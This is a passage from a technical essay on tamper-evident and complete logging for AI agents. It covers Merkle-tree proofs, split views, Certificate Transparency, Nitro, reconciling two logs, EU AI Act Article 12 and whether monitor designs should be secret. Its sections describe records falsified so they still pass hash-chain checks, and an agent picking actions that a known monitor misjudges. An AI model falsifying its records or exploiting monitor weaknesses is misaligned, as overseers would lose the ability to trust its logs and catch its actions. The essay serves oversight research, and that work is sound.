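All these schemes assume that the recorder is honest until somebody takes it over. That assumption suits a company that worries about its own agent, but not a customer or regulator who worries about the company, since the company may have run a dishonest recorder from the first entry. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) therefore treats the log's operator as untrusted from the start and relies on outsiders who keep copies of old hashes.

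A plain hash chain would work for proving that a log was not altered, but checking it is slow. To confirm that one entry belongs to the chain, an auditor needs a value for every later entry. In a log of 80 million entries, checking a randomly chosen entry takes 40 million hashes on average, or 800 megabytes at 20 bytes each.

A Merkle tree arranges the hashes so that the auditor needs only a few. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, is left. With eight entries it looks like this:

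```
                     h1-8
              /                \
          h1-4                  h5-8
         /    \                /    \
     h1-2      h3-4        h5-6      h7-8
     /  \      /  \        /  \      /  \
    h1  h2    h3  h4      h5  h6    h7  h8
```

Here $h_3$ is the hash of entry 3, $h_{3\text{-}4}$ is the hash of $h_3$ and $h_4$ joined, and $h_{1\text{-}8}$ is the root. A change to any entry changes the root. The operator signs and publishes each new root.

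An **inclusion proof** shows that a given entry is in the log. Suppose an auditor has the root $h_{1\text{-}8}$ and a copy of entry 3. The operator sends three hashes: $h_4$, $h_{1\text{-}2}$ and $h_{5\text{-}8}$. The auditor then works upward:

$$h_3 = H(X_3), \quad h_{3\text{-}4} = H(h_3 \| h_4), \quad h_{1\text{-}4} = H(h_{1\text{-}2} \| h_{3\text{-}4}), \quad h_{1\text{-}8} = H(h_{1\text{-}4} \| h_{5\text{-}8}).$$

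If the last result equals the published root, entry 3 is in the log exactly as the auditor has it. Real systems put a 0 in front of entries and a 1 in front of joined hashes, so that nobody can present one as the other. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of 80 million entries contains about 27 hashes.

A **consistency proof** shows that a longer log still contains everything in a shorter one. Suppose a monitor saved the root when the log had six entries. In the convention that most public logs use, that root was

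$$R_6 = H(h_{1\text{-}4} \| h_{5\text{-}6}).$$

The log now has eight entries. The operator sends $h_{1\text{-}4}$, $h_{5\text{-}6}$ and $h_{7\text{-}8}$. The monitor hashes the first two together and compares the result with its saved $R_6$. It then computes $H(h_{1\text{-}4} \| H(h_{5\text{-}6} \| h_{7\text{-}8}))$ and compares that with the new root. If both match, the monitor has verified, without seeing any entries, that the first six are unchanged and in the same order. It can then discard the old root and keep the new one.

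The guarantee depends entirely on the saved root. *Verifiable data structures*, transparency.dev's guide to software for such logs, warns that someone could recalculate the whole tree to include a tampered record, and that an auditor without historical roots could not detect it. A hash chain has the same weakness, but a Merkle tree's proofs are much shorter.

### Proof sizes and speed

Crosby and Wallach filled a prototype with 80 million events by replaying four million events from their university department's servers 20 times. An inclusion proof for a randomly chosen event averaged 3,100 bytes, compared with the 540 bytes that 27 hashes alone would take. The proofs are larger partly because each node in the tree also stores 20 bytes of search data and each proof includes a second path, to the newest event. They are still about 260,000 times smaller than the 800 megabytes needed for a hash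 chain.

The prototype added 1,750 events per second on one processor core of a 2009-era computer. Signing the roots took 83% of that time, and moving the signing elsewhere raised the rate to 10,500. The prototype could produce 8,600 inclusion proofs per second for recent events, which were still in memory, but only 32 per second for events from anywhere in the log, because it had to look up each one on disk.

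The department's servers produced about ten events per second. An agent's recorder, which writes one entry per tool call, will usually produce fewer, so speed is no reason to avoid a Merkle tree. Storage isn't much of a reason either. The tree added 13.6 gigabytes to a 14-gigabyte log, or 170 bytes per event. The hashes take the same space however long the entries are, and an agent's entries often contain whole files or web pages, so the tree will often add proportionally less to an agent's log.

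The tree also works well with write-once storage. Once a group such as entries 1 to 4 is complete, $h_{1\text{-}4}$ never changes, so the operator can write it to the disc immediately.

Crosby and Wallach added a way to search the log without trusting its operator. Suppose the recorder flags every entry in which the agent sent data outside the company. Each node in the tree gets the flag if anything beneath it has one, and the flags are included in the hashes. When an auditor asks for all flagged entries, the operator returns them along with the hashes of the branches it left out. The auditor can verify that none of those branches has a flag, so the operator can't omit a flagged entry without being detected.

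The same flags allow controlled deletion. The operator can discard unflagged entries, keep the hashes above them, and prove that it deleted nothing it had to keep. In a test on the four million original events, keeping only those from one server removed 98% of the events and 95% of the tree's nodes, and the remaining tree still matched its root. A company that has to delete old records on schedule can use this method instead of destroying encryption keys. However, if the recorder doesn't flag an entry that should be flagged when it writes it, the search will miss that entry and the operator may delete it.

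Someone also has to check the roots. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will check a particular root is free to tamper with the entries it covers. They don't require every auditor to check everything, but every root needs some chance of being checked.

### Two histories for two readers

An operator can sign two different trees and show them to different readers, which cryptographers call a split view. Suppose an AI company keeps one log in which entry 6 shows its agent deleting a customer's files, and another in which entry 6 is harmless. It shows the first to its own safety team and the second to the customer. Both logs are append-only, so both readers receive valid inclusion and consistency proofs as long as each sees only one version.

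The two readers can expose it by comparing roots. If both have a signed root for a log of eight entries and the roots differ, the two signatures prove that the operator cheated. If one has a root for six entries and the other a root for eight, they can ask for a consistency proof between the two roots, which the operator can't produce. Crosby and Wallach suggest a gossip protocol, in which clients and auditors routinely pass on the signed roots they receive.

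Gossip works only if the roots reach someone who has seen the other version. A more organized method uses witnesses, outside parties that each remember the last root they approved. When the operator publishes a new root, each witness asks for a consistency proof from the old root to the new one and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. Readers ignore any root without enough witness signatures.

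The number of signatures readers require determines how many dishonest witnesses the operator needs to get two conflicting roots accepted. Suppose there are $n$ witnesses and readers require $k$ signatures. Each root then needs its own set of $k$ witnesses, and the two sets share at least $2k - n$ members. An honest witness never signs both roots, so the operator needs at least $2k - n$ dishonest ones. With five witnesses, one dishonest witness can be enough if readers require three signatures, but the operator needs three dishonest witnesses if readers require four.

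Witnesses handle only hashes and signatures, so a company can ask outsiders, even competitors, to witness an agent's log without showing them its contents. They still learn how fast the log grows, which reveals roughly how busy the agent is. Inclusion proofs can reveal more, because they can contain the hash of a neighboring entry. If that entry is short and predictable, such as "approved", a reader could hash a few guesses and find the one that matches. Adding a random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

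### Certificate Transparency

The best-known deployment of these ideas protects web browsing. A browser checks that it has reached the real google.com by verifying the site's certificate, which comes from one of several hundred certificate authorities. Any of them can issue a certificate for any site. In July 2011 an intruder used the Dutch authority DigiNotar to issue a valid certificate for google.com, and attackers may have used it for weeks before large-scale attacks on users in Iran came to light on August 28.

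Certificate Transparency, which Google proposed, puts certificates into public Merkle-tree logs. *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency* (Dowling, Günther and colleagues, 2016) describes how it works. An authority submits a certificate to a log and gets back a signed promise to include it within a fixed time. The site shows browsers that promise along with its certificate. Monitors download every new entry and look for suspicious certificates, while auditors check that the logs have kept their promises. The parties also exchange signed roots to detect split views.

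On September 14, 2015, the certificate authority Thawte certified two Google subdomains that Google had not asked it to certify, and Google employees detected this by September 17. In another case, Facebook's security team found two certificates that broke the company's internal rules and had them revoked within hours. Chrome and Safari now require publicly trusted certificates to come with signed promises from logs to record them, so authorities have a strong reason to log what they issue.

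Dowling and colleagues proved that a log operator can't present two different sets of entries for the same root, produce a valid inclusion proof for an entry that isn't in the log, or produce a valid consistency proof for a log whose earlier entries have changed. They also proved that a malicious monitor can't frame an honest operator for breaking a promise the operator kept. The proofs assume that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, and the proof about framing also assumes that nobody can forge the log's signatures.

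None of those results guarantees that the parties will compare roots, or that a monitor will tell the site's owner if it finds a false certificate. Dowling and colleagues leave the second problem to contracts.

An agent's log could use the same method, but it would be harder to review. Google knows which certificates it requested, so it can easily recognize a false one. A person reviewing an agent's log rarely has a list of the actions the agent should have taken. A Merkle tree can prove that the entry "deleted 40 files" was not altered, but the reviewer still has to work out whether deleting the files was part of the task.

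### Nitro

A log of tool calls may contain only the line "ran the build script", even though the script opened thousands of files and started hundreds of programs. To record these actions, the owner has to log system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. System calls come so fast that earlier tamper-evident loggers couldn't keep up. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) introduces Nitro, a logger that mostly keeps up.

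Its security definition, forward authenticity, takes the form of a game:

1. The attacker chooses log entries $M_1, \dots, M_q$, and the system records them.
2. The attacker takes over the machine and receives the current key, the current secret state, the running tag and every stored tag.
3. The attacker hands the auditor a log $M'_1, \dots, M'_r$ and a tag.

The attacker wins if the auditor accepts a log that doesn't begin with all $q$ original entries, unchanged. Truncating the log to remove any of those entries counts as a win, so a scheme that doesn't detect this fails the definition. Adding false entries after the first $q$ doesn't count, because nothing can prevent that after a takeover.

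Nitro keeps a running tag $T$, a key $K$ and a secret state $S$. For each entry it computes

$$T_i = T_{i-1} \oplus G_{K_i}(M_i),$$

where $G$ is a MAC and $\oplus$ combines two strings of bits by marking where they differ. It then derives three new values from the state with a keyed function $F$ whose outputs look random to anyone without the key:

$$S_{i+1} = F_{S_i}(0), \qquad K_{i+1} = F_{S_i}(1), \qquad P_i = F_{S_i}(2).$$

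The new state and key overwrite the old ones. Nitro also periodically stores $T_i \oplus P_i$, the running tag encrypted with the mask $P_i$. The auditor knows the starting state, so it can recompute all of these values. An attacker who gains access later can't decrypt the stored tags, because Nitro has overwritten the states that produced the masks.

The encrypted tags solve the problem that Ma and Tsudik's single running tag left open. Suppose Nitro stores a tag every 100 entries, and someone alters entry 742 in a log of 1,000. The stored tags match the ones the auditor computes up to entry 700 but not after, so the auditor can still trust the first 700 entries. Zhao and colleagues also prove this, but add that it matters most when the log is also stored on hardware that nobody can rewrite. On an ordinary disk, the attacker could wipe everything, which the auditor would notice but couldn't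 undo.

The Nitro paper proves that an attacker can violate the security definition only by breaking $F$ or $G$, or by guessing a tag. Nitro's tags are 64 bits long, so a guess succeeds about once in $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ attempts. KennyLoggings, an older system, does not meet the definition because it stores its tags unencrypted.

Nitro runs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and computes each tag immediately after the event. Loggers that queue entries for later processing leave a short gap when an attacker can gain control before the entries are protected. Nitro uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets administrators load small, automatically checked programs into the kernel, so installing it doesn't require rebuilding the kernel.

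Nitro gets most of its speed from giving each processor core its own key and running tag, so the cores don't wait for one another, and from leaving signed entries in memory for a while instead of writing them to disk immediately. It can delay the writing because an attacker can no longer change a signed entry unnoticed. Nitro also shortens the entries. In a simulation of a mail server, the standard Linux audit program produced 850 bytes per entry and Nitro produced 24. Separate keys for 36 cores mean more secrets to protect, but they take up only about 1.2 kilobytes, compared with 3.2 megabytes in KennyLoggings.

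Zhao and colleagues ran seven stress tests 30 times each and measured how much of the log each system lost. QuickLog2 was the fastest earlier tamper-evident logger. eAudit is fast but has no protection against tampering, and eAudit-SEC adds Nitro's cryptography to it.

| System | Tamper-evident | Lost in mail-server test | Lost while compiling Linux | Lost in the worst test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
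| QuickLog2 | Yes | 93.9% | 30.9% | 98.0% |
| eAudit-SEC | Yes | 35.7% | 9.8% | 52.1% |
| eAudit | No | 1.9% | 0% | 4.9% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0.4% | 0% | 2.2% |

They also report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in the stress tests, and 2 to 10 times better with everyday software such as Firefox. The eAudit-SEC results are the most informative because that system uses the same cryptography as Nitro but still loses up to half the log, which shows that the rest of the design matters as much as the cryptography. Compiling Linux is probably the most realistic of these tests for a coding agent, and Nitro lost none of the log in that test.

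In a separate test with two known attacks, each repeated 20 times, Nitro detected the tampering every time and correctly identified the unaltered entries. The proof already implied this result, so the test is mainly evidence that the software implements the design correctly.

The small losses under heavy load could still cause trouble for an auditor. Nitro signs each entry before placing it in the buffers, so if a full buffer drops an entry, the running tag will still include it and the check should fail, just as it would if an attacker had deleted the entry. An owner who gets false alarms whenever the machine is busy may start to ignore them. If an event is lost before it is signed, the log will pass every check even though the event is missing.

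## Whether a log records everything

A log can pass every check from the previous section and still leave out most of what an agent did. Signatures and hash chains protect a log's integrity, which means that nobody has changed the entries since the recorder wrote them. They don't make the log complete, which would require an entry for every relevant action.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the difference with an invented case. A firm states that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent's log has a valid signature and hash chain, and lists three emails with attachments. The mail gateway, which another team runs, delivered four such emails from the agent's account. The checks on the log were still correct, because nobody had altered its three entries.

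### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that no check on the log alone can close this gap. Suppose the auditor has to decide whether every email had approval, and consider two possible histories:

- In history $h_1$, the agent sends emails $a$ and $b$, both with approval.
- In history $h_2$, it sends $a$ and $b$ with approval and $c$ without, and $c$ never gets an entry.

The log $L$ contains $a$ and $b$ either way, so $L(h_1) = L(h_2)$. Let $f$ be any rule that reads the log and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". Then

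$$f(L(h_1)) = f(L(h_2)),$$

because the rule gets the same input both times. "Supported" would be wrong in $h_2$, and "contradicted" would be wrong in $h_1$. A rule that never gives a wrong verdict therefore has to return "undecidable".

The auditor needs a record that would differ between the two histories, and somebody other than the firm's agent team has to write it. A signature or hash chain doesn't help, because the recorder computes it from the entries, which are the same in both histories. Depositing the log's latest hash with an outsider doesn't help either.

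The result rules out what companies often claim, that their logs are "complete and tamper-proof". If the agent sent even one email without approval, that email refutes the firm's claim that it sent none, provided the record of approvals is complete. But to support the claim, the firm needs a record that would have revealed any such email.

The fourth email alone doesn't refute the claim. The agent may have sent it outside the logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao treats the email as undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

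### False records with valid chains

Zhao cites an experiment that tested this on real software. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record kept by the coding harness aider, then made aider falsify that record. Aider left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never produced in another 14. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check. A separate log, which the researchers' sandbox kept outside the harness, exposed all 28 falsehoods.

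Neither number is surprising. The chain had to verify because the harness computed it from the false entries, and the researchers knew in advance what was false. The more worrying finding came from SWE-agent, a widely used research harness that nobody had tampered with. It accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for one call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or one similar to it, calls were missing from SWE-agent's records in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 were SWE-agent's.

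Careful reading is a poor substitute for comparing a log with a second one. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked models and people whether records had been altered. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the clean ones. Human readers, voting in groups of three, caught 37% of the altered copies. Omissions were especially hard to notice. When asked whether aider's records were faithful, Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 faithful ones, which is little better than guessing.

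Agent frameworks rarely provide anything to compare the record with. Dai and colleagues audited 16 frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework's own software. Three kept an append-only log, but that same software wrote it. A language model carried out the audit and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from a second vendor also found no framework with such a record.

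### Complete mediation

To make a log complete by design, engineers aim for complete mediation, the requirement that every relevant action pass through the recorder. For the coding agent from the running example, this has three parts:

1. The agent has no other route to the things it acts on.
2. The recorder writes an entry before it lets the action go ahead.
3. If the recorder can't write the entry, the action doesn't happen.

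Recording everything is hard when the agent has a shell. The harness records that the agent ran a build script, but not the network connections that the script opened. Dai and colleagues logged these connections by confining each of 84 runs to an environment whose only route to the outside was a logging proxy. No outside connection succeeded by any other route.

An entry made before an action shows only that the agent was about to act. An entry made afterwards can include the result, but it is lost if the system crashes between the action and the entry. It is sensible to write both, so that a reviewer can see when an attempt has no recorded result. Jing's system, the one with the policy gate and the sandbox, goes further and records the decision, the execution, a receipt and a closing entry for each action.

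The third part makes the agent depend on its log, so a full disk stops the work. Jing tested this kind of failure with 32 cases in which something the system relied on was broken, such as a missing policy file or a ledger that it couldn't write to. The system blocked the action in 87.5% of them. That is a decent result for a prototype, but the log isn't guaranteed to be complete if the system carries on in the other 12.5%.

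Software can check each of an agent's actions in advance and write a tamper-evident record without slowing the agent down much. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. A model usually takes seconds to choose its next step.

An entry also has to contain enough to be useful. Nian and colleagues distinguish action coverage, the share of relevant actions that have an entry, from record fidelity, the share of necessary fields in each entry. An entry for a database call without the query counts fully toward coverage, but an auditor can't tell from it what the agent asked for. If a company's rule depends on a field that the recorder never writes, an auditor can't tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, even if every action has an entry.

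### Where to put the recorder

What a recorder can miss depends mostly on where it runs. There are four usual places:

| Recorder's location | What it sees | What it misses | Whom the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process, for example a logging function that the agent calls | Whatever the agent or its code reports, including reasons | Anything they don't report | The agent and all other code in the process |
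| The harness | Model replies, tool calls and their results | What a command does after it starts | The harness and the people who run it |
| A tool gateway | The exact calls that pass through it | Local work and any call that takes another route | The gateway's operator, and whatever blocks the other routes |
| The operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections | Why an action happened, and what a remote service did | The system's core and anyone with administrator rights |

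The first location is the weakest. Pirch and colleagues found that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious skill or tool can overwrite. Moving the recorder into the harness helps only if the agent's tools can't write to the harness's files, and even then only the harness records its own behavior. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* compares such a log to one kept by an aircraft's crew. The crew may be honest and careful, but the log's credibility depends on them. A flight recorder is more credible because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it.

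A gateway run by another team is closer to the flight recorder. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, also argues for recording what crossed the network instead of what a framework was set up to log. But a gateway for web services can't record the agent deleting a local file.

The operating system records a file's deletion along with thousands of other events. Zhang (2026) points out in *Right to History* that these records don't connect a file operation to the agent's action, such as "agent X modified document Y". An auditor may know that a program opened 4,000 files without knowing which instruction caused it to do so.

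These weaknesses are a good reason to log in two places. Dai and colleagues put their outside log at both boundaries of the harness, recording its traffic with the model and its effects on the machine, and one experiment showed why they needed both. In 14 runs, they made a harness replace any failing test result with a passing one before the model or the record received it. The log of model traffic therefore contained the same false result. The log of the machine's activity also included the test program's exit code, which indicates success or failure, and this revealed the substitution in all 11 runs where a test had failed. It raised no false alarms in 14 runs without tampering.

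Special hardware can reduce the trust a recorder requires. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) suggests running the tool gateway in one, so that a customer could check that the operator hadn't modified it, but leaves this to future work. The proof would cover only the gateway's code, so the designer would still have to close every route around the gateway.

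### Sequence numbers and receipts

Numbering log entries reveals a missing one only if the action got its number before the entry went missing. In that case, a log that goes from 41 to 43 shows that entry 42 is gone. A recorder that numbers entries as it writes them will produce an unbroken sequence no matter how many actions never reach it.

The numbers should therefore come from outside the harness. For example, the tool gateway could number each call as it arrives, and the harness could copy that number into its log. If the gateway has reached 40 and the log has 38 entries, two calls are missing, and the gaps in the numbering show which. The auditor has to get the final count from the gateway, because a log missing only its last entries would have no gaps.

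Services that the agent acts on can also supply evidence. A mail server can confirm a message's delivery time, recipient and attachment hash. In Zhao's email example, the authorization server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the message at 10:02:15 to the same recipient with the same attachment hash. The agent's log matched both, so the auditor had three consistent records from different sources.

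An auditor should collect such receipts directly from the service. If the service sends them only to the agent, the agent can hide an action by discarding both the receipt and the log entry.

The recorder could also sign a receipt for each entry, and the mail gateway could refuse any message that arrives without one, much as browsers refuse unlogged certificates. The agent would then have to record each message before sending it, but only when using services that check for receipts.

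### Comparing two logs

Once there are two records, someone has to compare them. Let $R$ be the set of actions in the harness's record and $G$ the set in the outside log. Then

$$G \setminus R = \text{actions that the record omits},$$

$$R \setminus G = \text{actions that the record may have invented}.$$

Accountants call this reconciliation and do it in both directions. They check recorded sales against deliveries to find invented sales, and deliveries against recorded sales to find missing ones. In Zhao's email case, the log contains $R = \{1, 2, 3\}$ and the gateway's record contains $G = \{1, 2, 3, 4\}$, so only checking the gateway's record against the log shows that email 4 is missing.

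The comparison is easy when each action has the same identifier in both logs. Without a shared identifier, the auditor has to match entries by time and content, and two similar emails sent a second apart can look like one. A missing identifier doesn't prove wrongdoing. In another of Zhao's cases, the agent's entry has no identifier and the authorization server has lost its log for that hour. The auditor can report poor record-keeping, but not that the agent acted without approval.

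Dai and colleagues tested how well an automatic comparison works when the checker has one record that it hasn't seen before:

| Set of records | Fabrications found | Changed entries found | Omissions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 runs, five harnesses | 38 of 43 | 28 of 28 | 43 of 44 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 19 of 19 | 16 of 17 | 29 of 30 |

The GPT-5.5 results are the better evidence because the researchers fixed every rule before those runs began. On the 84 clean records in that set, the check for invented or changed entries raised no false alarms. The check for omissions reported only calls that SWE-agent had dropped.

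On the DeepSeek runs, reconciliation flagged 37 of 115 clean records even with the exceptions that the researchers had listed beforehand. Most of these contained a final tool result that the harness had never sent back to the model, so the log of model traffic had no matching entry. Further exceptions reduced the number to one, but the researchers wrote some of them after reading the records. A company that sets up reconciliation should expect a similar period of false alarms with each new record format.

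The check also has to catch fabrications by someone who knows how it works. A model that knew the checking rules got 35 of 100 fabrications past the original check. After a one-line repair, the check caught all 50 fabrications the model attempted, even though the model knew about the repair.

Whoever runs the outside log could falsify it too. Dai and colleagues tested their log by obtaining the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the log byte for byte. This is a good check on model traffic, but no provider has a copy of what happened on the company's own machine.

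An action can still be missing from both logs. If each log independently missed 1% of actions, about one in 10,000 would be missing from both. Real gaps aren't independent, because an action that avoids the harness may well avoid the gateway for the same reason. The tests also covered tasks of at most seven minutes, so they give little idea of how well reconciliation works for an agent that runs for days and starts its own helpers.

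### Three logging systems for agents

Researchers have built several logs specifically for agents, and they promise different things about completeness.

Zhang's system, PunkGo, is for people who run agents on their own computers. Only one program, the kernel, can add to the log. It checks that an action is within the agent's permissions and budget, adds a consecutively numbered entry to a Merkle tree, and returns a receipt with the entry's number and hash. Zhang argues that every action that passes both checks gets an entry, and calls this property completeness.

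The definition leaves out actions that PunkGo refuses, although an attempt to do something forbidden is often what a monitor most needs to see. In a test with 20 actions, PunkGo recorded all 15 permitted ones and none of the 5 forbidden ones, as designed. Zhang argues that the budget discourages repeated attempts because each one uses some of it. But as Zhang describes the steps, the kernel refuses a forbidden action before the step that deducts from the budget. Recording refusals is possible as an optional extension and should probably be the default.

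The more serious omission is that PunkGo's log contains every submission but can miss actions, because the kernel doesn't run commands. The agent runs a command elsewhere and submits a description with hashes of the input and output, and the kernel checks only the format. An agent that submits nothing leaves no entry, and one that submits a false description gets a valid entry for it. Zhang acknowledges that the kernel records what agents claim to have done.

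The prototype is fast enough for personal use. An entry takes a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and the kernel handles about 400 actions per second. Producing a proof for one entry takes 19 milliseconds in a log of 10,000 entries, but the prototype slows down so much as the log grows that Zhang couldn't finish a test with 100,000.

Bindschaedler and colleagues state explicitly that completeness is not a goal of their Agent Flight Recorder. The recorder sits at a gateway and writes eight groups of fields for each action, including what the model proposed, what ran, what changed and who approved it. It puts each batch of 100 events into a Merkle tree and publishes the root on a blockchain, so that two companies in a dispute don't need to have agreed on a neutral party beforehand.

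In tests at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, the recorder detected every edit, deletion, reordering and split view. These attacks all change a history after the recorder has written it, so the tests don't cover actions that never reached the gateway. The researchers add that if someone suppresses an event before the recorder closes its group of 100, the suppression can't be detected from the log alone.

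The system takes a median of 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for plain logging. Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain. Most of the measurements come from artificial workloads, and the real agent traces contained only 38 events.

**Jing's ledger.** Jing asked a question that the other two papers don't, which is whether a ledger stays complete when several programs write to it at once. With one action at a time, all four entries for each action were present. With concurrent writers, entries disappeared without any error message:

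| Programs writing at once | Entries lost at first | Entries lost after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

In this test, the programs interfered with one another and damaged some lines without any attacker involved. The fix was ordinary engineering: a lock that lets only one program write at a time, a single write for each entry, and an instruction to save the data to disk before continuing. Each write then took about 4.5 times as long. Jing repeated the test five times at each level and lost nothing.

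The software that read the ledger also skipped damaged lines silently, so a reviewer would have seen no sign that anything was missing. Jing recommends a separate check that counts these lines. Teams that run many agents on one machine should probably do this kind of load test before they work on cryptography, since a signature is of little use on a log that loses a third of its entries.

### What EU law requires

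Article 12 of the EU AI Act, the best-known legal duty to keep logs of AI systems, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, to monitoring by the provider after sale, and to monitoring by the organization that uses it.

The duty doesn't apply yet, because the EU has postponed it from August 2, 2026, the starting date Zhang gave in February 2026. The amendment took effect on July 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duty now starts on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Whether an agent counts as high-risk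 depends on its use, so an agent that screens job applicants may fall under the duty, while one that fixes bugs usually won't.

Article 12 doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it prescribes no cryptographic protection, and its text doesn't mention hash chains, signatures or append-only storage. It requires the ability to record relevant events, but not a complete log with an entry for every action. It also doesn't require a second log or an independent writer. It sets detailed minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, which must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

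*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* reads the duty more broadly. It argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough where people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. Article 12 gives that reading some support by requiring traceability that suits the system's purpose, but it lists no such records outside biometric identification.

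Technical standards may end up stricter than the law. Zhao quotes a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, that requires tamper-evident audit records. The draft creates no legal duty. Its minimum list of fields includes the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email, so a log could meet that minimum, with every signature valid, and still not show where the agent sent a customer's file.

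## Whether the design of oversight should be secret

The cryptographic protections for logs don't depend on hiding how they work. An agent that knows every step of Schneier and Kelsey's scheme still can't rewrite an old entry, because the recorder has erased the key. But a model that monitors whether actions are dangerous makes mistakes, and an agent that knew which ones could choose actions the monitor would misjudge. That is a reason to keep the monitor's details secret, though people who work in computer security have long distrusted this kind of reasoning.

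### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second was that a cipher must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Petitcolas writes in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that, in the modern version, a cryptosystem's security "must lie in the choice of its keys only". Designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge.

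Designers can follow Kerckhoffs's principle and still keep a design secret. Petitcolas points out that they only have to assume, while they create the method, that the enemy will know it. An army may keep its cipher machine secret if its messages would still be safe after the enemy captured one. Kerckhoffs warned against relying on attackers not knowing how the system works, which is now called "security by obscurity".

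The key is the part to keep secret because it is easy to replace. Kerckhoffs included ease of replacement in his third requirement, which people often forget, according to *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, the introduction to a reprint. If the enemy learns a key, the correspondents choose another, and the old key reveals nothing about the new one. An army has to replace its machine once the enemy learns of a weakness in it.

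We can test the possible secrets of an oversight system in the same way:

| Possible "key" | What it takes to replace it | What the old one reveals about the new one |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Generating a new number | Nothing |
| Hidden test case, such as a decoy password file | Writing and checking another test | Something, since tests for the same danger tend to look alike |
| Alarm threshold, such as a file size | Changing one number | A lot, if only a narrow range of values is useful |
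| Monitor's prompt | Rewriting it and measuring its error rate again | Most of it, since the new prompt has to forbid the same actions |
| Monitor model | Training or choosing another model | Probably a lot, if similar training produces similar mistakes |

Only the seed, the number from which a program computes its random choices, fully behaves like a key. The overseers can replace it before every draw, so they don't need to notice that an old one leaked. Hidden test cases are the next closest. They work almost like a key if the developer can easily produce thousands of varied tests, but not if the developer has ten good tests and reuses them.

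Replacing a leaked monitor prompt does not restore security as replacing a leaked key would, even though the prompt is easy to edit. An agent that has read one version knows most of what the next will say, and the model that reads the prompt still has the same weaknesses.

A secret seed can hide which sessions a person will check, but it can't make the person or model doing the checking notice a violation. Oversight can therefore select sessions in a way that satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, which says a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Current monitors don't meet that standard when they judge the sessions.

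### The case for secrecy

The 17% rate at which Claude Code's auto mode let dangerous actions through is an average over actions that were not chosen to exploit the monitor's weaknesses. A hostile agent that knew which kinds of action get through could attempt only those, and close to 100% of its dangerous actions could then get through.

Such weaknesses are also hard to fix. A programmer can often correct a flaw in ordinary software by changing a few lines. If a language model misjudges some kind of action, its owner can add an instruction or train it further, but either change may make the model block harmless actions or cause a new mistake elsewhere. Until the owner finds a fix that works, publishing the weakness helps attackers and does little for defenders.

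Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) criticize secrecy in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, but they accept as technically correct the idea that hiding a system's workings can protect it. If two systems have the same defenses, the undocumented one may be harder to attack, because the attacker first has to find out how it works.

There is also some evidence from real attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared software flaws disclosed in full to the public with flaws disclosed through limited channels. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the report. But publishing a specific flaw is more dangerous than publishing a design, so these findings are weaker evidence on whether a company should describe how its monitor works.

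### When disclosure helps

The slogan "there is no security through obscurity" seems to contradict the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships". Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, explains that each is right under different conditions. It depends on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
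|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

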